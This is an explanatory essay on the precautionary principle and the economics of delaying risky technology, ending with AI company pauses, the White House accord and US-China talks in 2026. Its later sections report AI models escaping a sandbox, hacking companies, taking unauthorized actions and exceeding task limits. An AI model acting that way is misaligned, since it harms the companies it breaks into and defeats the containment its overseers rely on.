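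The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted the weak form of the precautionary principle but objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids everything, including doing nothing. It rules out a nuclear power station because the station might melt down. But a country without nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the planet, so the principle rules that out too. Sunstein thought people fail to notice this because they concentrate on one danger, often the one easiest to picture, and ignore the dangers of the alternative.

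The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to rescue something stronger than the Rio version. He proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called *maximin*, but only under conditions he took from John Rawls:

- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.
- People care relatively little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees them.
- The other options could have outcomes that people cannot accept.

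Gardiner added that only realistic threats count, since otherwise any fantasy could block any invention.

Mirror bacteria fit these conditions well, because the probabilities are unknown, hardly anyone would miss the organism, and the worst outcome could be intolerable. Advanced AI fits them badly, because a person with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what it could offer. Solar geoengineering also fails the test, because refusing it might lead to mass deaths too. Gardiner therefore avoids Sunstein's objection, but his rule settles few of the hard cases. For the rest, someone has to weigh the benefits of waiting against the harms.

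### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the basic argument for waiting, using the example of a natural area that could be developed. If the owner preserves it now, they can still develop it later, but they cannot undo development. When better information is expected, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this *option value*.

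Suppose a technology yields a benefit B each year and has a probability q of causing an irreversible loss L, counted after subtracting any benefits it brings in that case. T years of study would reveal whether it is dangerous. Waiting avoids the loss if the technology is dangerous, and wastes T years of benefits if it is safe. So waiting is better when

q × L > (1 − q) × B × T

With q at 1 per cent, B at 1 and T at 10 years, the right-hand side is 9.9, so L must exceed 990. The loss must therefore be worth more than 990 years of the technology's benefits. If the technology would add 1 per cent to world income, that loss equals about ten years of world income. Few products could do that much damage, but an engineered pandemic might, and human extinction would.

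| Chance of the loss | Years of study | Waiting is better if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 years of benefits |
| 1% | 10 | 990 years |
| 1% | 1 | 99 years |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9,990 years |

The result depends on two assumptions that often fail. One is that study will find the danger, and the other is that nobody else adopts the technology in the meantime. Let d be the chance that study detects a danger that exists, and r the chance that a rival causes the loss anyway. If study never raises a false alarm, the condition becomes

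q × d × (1 − r) × L > (1 − q) × B × T

If study would detect the danger only half the time, L must exceed 1,980 for waiting to be worthwhile. If there is also a 90 per cent chance that a rival goes ahead, L must exceed 19,800. Waiting is never worthwhile if study has no chance of detecting the danger (d = 0) or a rival is certain to go ahead (r = 1). Ten years of extra study in 1930 would have revealed nothing about CFCs and the ozone layer, so d was close to zero for that danger.

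*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) builds on the first of these failures. If regulators can discover AI's harms only by watching people use it, delay postpones that discovery as well as the benefits, so faster adoption is generally better. The argument is stronger if adopters can change their minds later. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

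Schools are a good example for Gans, but researchers could learn how AI affects pupils without every school adopting it. A trial in a few hundred schools might be enough. His argument is much weaker for a harm that a single use could cause, such as the release of a new pathogen.

In another paper, Gans finds that in many situations, making companies liable for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. Liability can deter harms that a company could afford to pay for, but it does little to deter a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and the people it kills cannot sue.

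Governments can also keep their options open by preparing to act. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want them to build the capacity to govern powerful AI now, before they know which rules they will need. This is one response to the Collingridge dilemma. It sacrifices few of the technology's benefits, though a government that can act may still decide too late.

### Adopting a little at a time

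In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model the choice between adopting a new technology quickly and waiting. Each of the many sectors in their model economy can use either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have very harmful uses. If it does, disaster strikes at an unpredictable time, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

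Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and each sector using the technology has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck with it. After t quiet years, the chance that a disaster is still to come is

0.2 × e^(−0.05t) / (0.2 × e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

That is about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. A sector should switch once its extra output this year outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck.

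Suppose the new technology's output grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, so that after 20 years it produces about 13 per cent more. In a sector where the disaster would cancel out everything produced, the expected loss is 11 per cent of the old output, so switching is worthwhile. In a sector where the damage would be twice as large, the expected loss is 27 per cent, so that sector should wait. By year 40, both sectors should have switched.

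In this example, full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology's growth advantage is three times as large. Acemoglu and Lensman admit this looks odd. Adoption takes longer because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less and a permanent loss matters more.

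The result depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back as soon as the disaster struck, none would have a reason to delay adoption. The model also assumes that society learns as time passes, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Gans disputes this assumption, and Acemoglu and Lensman identify learning through early use as a subject for future work.

The 40-year figure also depends heavily on a less noticeable assumption, that the new technology starts out no better than the old. Switching early would then bring almost no benefit, and by the model's formula no sector should switch for the first 18 years. If the new technology began 50 per cent better, about 12 per cent of sectors should adopt it immediately. The dates are therefore only illustrations, but the model still gives a good reason to start with the sectors where failure would do least harm.

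In this model, companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use could slow them down, but a single rate for every sector would not correct the order in which sectors adopt. That order matters if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that regulators could instead let low-risk sectors choose freely and ban the technology elsewhere until it looks safer.

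### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his example, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption. One more year of AI therefore costs 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of one year's, and brings a gain of 10 per cent, so it is worth continuing. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to further consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the cost then equals the gain.

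How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, and if γ is 3, each adds a quarter as much as the previous one.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
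|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the loss from the first year is 12 per cent, and people should not use the AI at all.

Jones also considers a single gamble, taken when people adopt AI. When γ is 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in exchange for 10 per cent growth. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1 per cent, because well-being has a ceiling. But if AI brings the faster growth and halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29 per cent. Longer lives are the same kind of benefit as the lives at risk, so their value does not fall off in the way that the value of extra consumption does.

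Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would disagree, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Jones acknowledges this objection, and he also acknowledges that safety research during a delay might reduce the risk. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in his code and found that a pause was best in some of the cases he had examined.

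### The cost of delay

Delaying a technology can cause many deaths. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year, an average of over a million a month. But regulators waited for trials with tens of thousands of volunteers before approving the vaccines. Companies finished these trials within months by running stages of testing in parallel, so some of the harm from deliberation can be avoided by doing it faster.

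Thierer (2020), in *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, defends *permissionless innovation*, under which governments allow new technologies unless they are shown to be harmful. He argues that banning inventions because of imagined worst cases also prevents the best cases, such as robotic exoskeletons that help people with spinal injuries to walk and self-driving vehicles that might save many lives. Like Wildavsky, he trusts trial and error, and he adds that people often reject what they dislike. For example, Google stopped selling its camera-equipped glasses to consumers within two years, after critics complained about privacy.

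Thierer thinks that anyone who wants to slow a technology should have to show that the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. He accepts safety standards, product recalls, warning labels and informal codes of conduct as milder precautions.

Thierer's standard works well for a product that a company can recall. It would have been less useful for leaded petrol, because the slow poisoning that Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 was not immediate and could not yet be proved. Thierer also dismissed fears of AI running amok as "far-fetched fantasies". That view is harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face, even though the attack hurt nobody.

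Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the argument about delay to AI that far exceeds human abilities. He considers only the interests of people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He puts their average remaining life at 40 years. If superintelligence cured ageing and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect another 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy if

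(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. But a patient can refuse surgery, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who objected.

He then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. Suppose that launching today would carry a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. If research cuts the risk by 1 per cent a year, the best choice under his formula is to launch immediately, because the risk falls too slowly to justify waiting. If research cuts it by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about nine years, and at 50 per cent a year it is about four.

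These waits are probably too short, because the formula uses an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent. In a population of eight billion, that would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number implied by Bostrom's own daily figure. With the actual death rate, the nine-year wait becomes about 20 years. The right wait within his model is somewhere between the two, because the death rate among people now living will rise as they age.

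Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers can study the finished system. He therefore favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause might drive the work into secret military programmes, discredit later warnings if it came too early, or become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

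Counting future generations could reverse the conclusion. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. Delay can also be better for people alive today. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people, or 8 per cent of the world's population, would die in ten years. A ten-year delay that cut the chance of extinction by more than 8 percentage points would be expected to save more lives than it lost, even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths.

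In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Binder (2021) found, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish developers would accept more. Better safety techniques might then encourage developers to launch sooner, which would offset some of the safety gained.

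### How often regulators raise false alarms

In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms, the kind of case that opponents of precaution often cite. They concluded that only four were cases in which regulators had acted against a risk that proved nonexistent or much smaller than feared. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or nobody had regulated it.

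One of the four was the American response to swine flu in 1976. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and a small number of them developed a paralysing illness linked to the vaccine. The others involved the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease.

The review is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it cannot show that only 4 or 5 per cent of precautions are mistaken. The 88 cases were ones somebody had complained about, not a random sample of regulations. Cases that scientists still disputed might prove to be false alarms. The review also left out inventions that companies abandoned because they expected years of delay, and nobody keeps a list of those. Tickner was not neutral, because he had taken part in the Wingspread meeting.

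A count of cases also leaves out how much harm each one did, and ignoring one valid warning can do more harm than heeding many false ones. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. If the drug had been safe, her refusal would only have made Americans wait longer for another sedative. In other countries, it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies.

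### Changing the order of inventions

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed in 2022 that governments and funders pay more attention to the order in which technologies arrive. Their principle, *differential technology development*, is to develop technologies that reduce risk before those that increase it, and to delay the dangerous ones where possible. Bostrom had suggested a similar idea in 2002.

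Suppose a tool that makes pathogens easier to design will arrive in ten years, and a vaccine that works against most of them in 15 years. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent while the tool exists without the vaccine, the chance over those five years is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 per cent. Bringing the vaccine forward by four years would reduce it to 2 per cent. Delaying the tool by four years would do the same, but people would also lose four years of whatever good the tool does.

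Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of helpful technology. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less likely to go wrong, as containment buildings do for nuclear reactors. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects, as vaccines do. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do for coal. Funding any of these requires no ban, and a country can do it alone without falling behind its rivals, as it might if it gave up the dangerous technology.

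It is hard to know in advance which technologies reduce risk. The dispute over gain-of-function research is partly about this, and AI has a similar problem. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. The method made models easier to control, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which probably intensified competition between companies.

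Such mistakes are less likely with a technology that offers little to an attacker, such as better ventilation against airborne disease. Sandbrink and colleagues also think the principle can help after a harmful technology has spread, when its dangers are easier to identify. Governments began subsidising wind and solar power long after the world came to depend on coal, and the falling price of both has made coal easier to replace.

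## Whether societies and companies can hold a technology back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Grace (2022) rejects the common assumption that a rival will always go ahead with a valuable technology, which would make waiting pointless. She lists technologies that she thinks have substantial economic value, but that people have pursued far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, human cloning, genetically modified food and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although by her figures the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year.

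Grace also thinks the economic pressure to adopt a technology is weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, collects what it calls "resisted technological temptations". AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would have fallen on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for the three cases the group has investigated:

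| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organizations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 |

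About a dozen other cases, including airships and land mines, are listed only as plausible candidates. The collection may miss many more, because technologies that nobody built leave few records. It may also include technologies that were less valuable than they seemed. Grace wonders, for example, whether biological weapons are useful at all.

"Holding back" can mean delaying a technology, restricting it or abandoning it. Most of Grace's examples are delays or restrictions. Regulators delay a new drug until it finishes its trials, and some countries restrict genetically modified crops that others grow freely. Abandonment is rarer and usually local. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while China was building new ones. The Montreal Protocol is unusual because nearly every country gave up most uses of CFCs, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell.

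A local ban is enough when the danger is local, but it does much less against a technology that could harm the whole world if a single country used it. Grace counters that an AI system likely to destroy its own makers would be worthless to them, so they would have no economic reason to build it. This would deter them only if they believed in the danger, and she accepts that they might not.

Her examples show that valuable technologies can be stopped. They are weaker evidence that societies stop the right ones, since AI Impacts itself estimates that some of this restraint led to many deaths.

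### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacterium might escape from the laboratory. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

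In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to proceed. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk. For riskier work, scientists would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments would stay on hold, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules for the scientists it funded. It relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

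Scientists had good reasons to comply. Most of the work stopped for only about seven months, and the few laboratories able to do the work depended largely on public grants. No company yet sold products made with the technique. Lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that they could be liable for injuries, and many scientists feared that Congress would impose stricter rules if they did not regulate themselves. The pause on mirror life has benefited from similar conditions, but very few apply to advanced AI.

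The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then setting up Biopreparat, a biological weapons agency that later used genetic engineering to try to make germs resistant to antibiotics. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose and then lift the moratorium. The scientists were well informed and had the power to stop their research, but they did not represent the people who might have caught an escaped microbe.

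Residents had more say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments in 1976 and asked a board of local people to study them. After months of questioning scientists on both sides, the board recommended allowing the work with extra precautions, which the council made law in 1977. The people exposed to the danger had good information and a council that could have refused. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the delay did no obvious lasting damage to research.

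### Bodies built for deliberation

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies. Its board had equal numbers of members from both parties. The OTA published about 750 reports, which usually described several options without recommending one, so its influence is hard to trace. In 1983 it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. The OTA's study probably helped, but unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for the law.

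The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could inform legislators but had no power to delay a product. In 1995, a new Republican majority in Congress closed it to save its budget of about $20 million a year. Some critics also thought its reports took too long to be useful.

Denmark gave ordinary citizens a larger role. In a *consensus conference*, about 15 people with no special knowledge of a technology read about it, question experts in public and write recommendations. The first, in 1987, was about genetic engineering. Parliament afterwards excluded work on animals from a national biotechnology programme. In 1989 another panel opposed the general use of radiation to preserve food, and parliament allowed it only for dried spices. The board that ran the conferences lost its public funding at the end of 2011.

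A *citizens' assembly* is usually larger, with members chosen by lottery to resemble the population. The clearest evidence that assemblies can change decisions comes from outside technology. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended a more liberal abortion law, and in 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by about two to one. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

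Governments that are already open to changing their minds may be the most willing to consult citizens, so these bodies may be less effective than their successes suggest. None of them had to stop a product that was already earning billions or one that a rival country was racing to build.

### Bostrom's four ways to stabilize the world

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a world in which some future invention would devastate civilization by default:

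1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that fewer of them would cause the harm.
3. Give states the power to stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out an attack.
4. Create global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

He thinks the first two have limited promise. Stopping all technological development would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and he considers permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe in itself. He supports restricting particular dangerous technologies, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium. But delaying a weapon does not solve the problem if someone eventually builds it and no defence is ever found.

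Changing people's motives would help little against rare attackers. Suppose an invention lets an average person kill somewhere between a million people and everyone alive. That range spans about four powers of ten, and we can treat each as equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization then varies over a similar range. Halving the number of willing attackers reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would prevent devastation in about 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5 per cent, of cases. Bostrom's own estimate is 5 to 10 per cent. He is more hopeful when only a few states have the weapon, because making even one or two of them more peaceful could matter a great deal.

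For the third option he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, a system that wrongly accused one innocent person in 10,000 would produce that ratio, and would accuse about 800,000 innocent people worldwide.

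Surveillance would not prevent a war between governments that each had reasons to strike first. Bostrom's fourth option, a global authority that could ban a weapon and inspect every country for it, is meant to address that danger. Some dangers would require both surveillance and a global authority. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others.

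Bostrom concedes that such powers could protect a dictator from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control private life. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand years. Permanent tyranny would meet the definition of an existential catastrophe, whereas humanity could recover from the devastation Bostrom wants to prevent.

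Suppose the controls would prevent a share s of a devastation that otherwise has probability v, but would add a probability t of permanent tyranny, which is k times as bad. They are worth having only if

v × s > k × t

If devastation has a 20 per cent chance, the controls would halve that chance, and tyranny is five times as bad as devastation, then the controls are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of tyranny by less than 2 percentage points. Nobody knows any of these numbers. Bostrom claims only that a vulnerable world would be a strong additional reason for such controls, not that their benefits outweigh their dangers.

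He also doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious, because building a surveillance system would take years and a dangerous discovery might spread in days. A state could build the system early and leave most of it unused, but a future ruler could then switch it on.

Nielsen takes the danger seriously but wants a response that keeps most of the benefits of liberal institutions. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps including an "AI danger tax". He also notes that international controls on plutonium help stop people who could otherwise build nuclear bombs from doing so. Such controls are far less intrusive than watching everyone, but they work only when a weapon needs something rare.

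### AI companies in 2026

Most of the decisions to hold back AI in 2026 followed incidents or warnings from tests:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What prompted it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training | The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| August | Anthropic halted some training | Unauthorized actions by its agents | Anthropic |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Further incidents | OpenAI |
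| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | OpenAI |
| September | Six companies signed a White House accord | No single incident, though it followed several | The companies and President Trump |
| November | Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model | No incident, according to the company | Anthropic |

Anthropic once pledged in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced this pledge with a policy of pausing only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In July employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They could press their employers to slow down but had no authority to make them do so.

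OpenAI and Anthropic were learning by trial and error, and the first pauses came after systems had already caused trouble. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar decision at Anthropic.

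Outsiders also depended on the companies to report what had gone wrong. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists further break-ins by models from Google and Meta. In September, Google disclosed that its model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

OpenAI came closer to deliberating before adoption when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers found that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks, and the company stopped the release before customers could use it. But the people who would have been exposed to the model had no part in the decision, and OpenAI remained free to reverse it.

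### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering giving it legal force.

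The companies met officials again on 3 December to agree on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance.

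An auditor could give directors better information than they had before the Hugging Face attack. But the December milestones do not give the auditor, or anyone else outside the company, the power to stop a model. A president and six companies reached the accord without a citizens' panel or a vote in Congress.

### Anthropic's delay

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay (quoted in UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*).

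Anthropic used the delay in pretraining its next model to strengthen its security and make its models follow their intended rules more reliably. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

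Anthropic also began a trial rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable. The aim is to prevent *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a new model normally took four months to develop, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by up to 12 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by up to 50 to 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models.

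Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or see when training begins. The company also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the October prospectus for its stock market listing. Tech Trenches accepts that this makes the delay more credible, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. METR, which agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's safety practices, might be able to check more.

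The delay did not stop Anthropic from selling new products. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused general releases but had continued to release models in recent months. Updated versions of its two most powerful models came out on 9 November. The pause seems to have covered only some newer models.

This is still the best example of a leading AI company slowing down without an immediate accident forcing it to, though the summer's break-ins had shown what could go wrong. The delay was short, and Anthropic could end it whenever it chose.

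### Whether one company can wait alone

Amodei believes that careful companies can lead others to be more careful, a process he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it. That is plausible for a practice that requires little sacrifice. There is much less evidence that rivals would copy a long pause, which could make a company lose its lead.

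OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, states that the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that the company often cannot tell whether others follow comparable standards. A simple game shows why this matters. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both pause and 1 if neither does, and a company that pauses alone gets 0. The result depends on what a company gains by continuing while the other pauses:

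| Gain from continuing while the rival pauses | Best choice |
|---|---|
| 2 points | Pause if the rival is more than 50% likely to pause |
| 4 points | Continue, whatever the rival does |

In the first case, each company would like to pause if it could trust the other to pause too, so inspections or a shared measure of progress might be enough. In the second, each would break an agreement to pause even if it trusted the other to keep it, so they need an authority that can punish violations. Both companies' leaders speak as if they are in the first case, but investors who want new products may push them towards the second.

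OpenAI proposes capability thresholds that no company should cross until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. It also wants limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, and writes that society must decide where to set them, but does not explain how society would do so.

Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess risks when they start training an advanced model, when they start using it internally and when they release it. Independent evaluators would have access similar to employees'. Government bodies could block training, internal use or release if the danger was unacceptable. States could set stricter rules than the federal government in many areas. Such a law would give a public body both good information and the power to block a model, which the accord does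 not.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that claim is wrong, regulators might follow every step of Amodei's plan and still approve a dangerous system.

### The United States and China

An American law could not slow Chinese companies. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). According to the Mint article *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the talks are meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test models, keep human judgement in control and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

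Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The two governments are trying to set a limit before the most dangerous uses become routine, and they have the power to refuse those uses. Compliance would be hard to verify, because an officer who approves whatever the AI recommends is technically involved.

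Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He prefers to slow development while restricting exports of advanced chips to China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

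Their disagreement depends largely on how long safety research takes. If the United States were a year ahead of China, it could take six extra months for that research without China's agreement, but it would fall behind if it took ten years alone.
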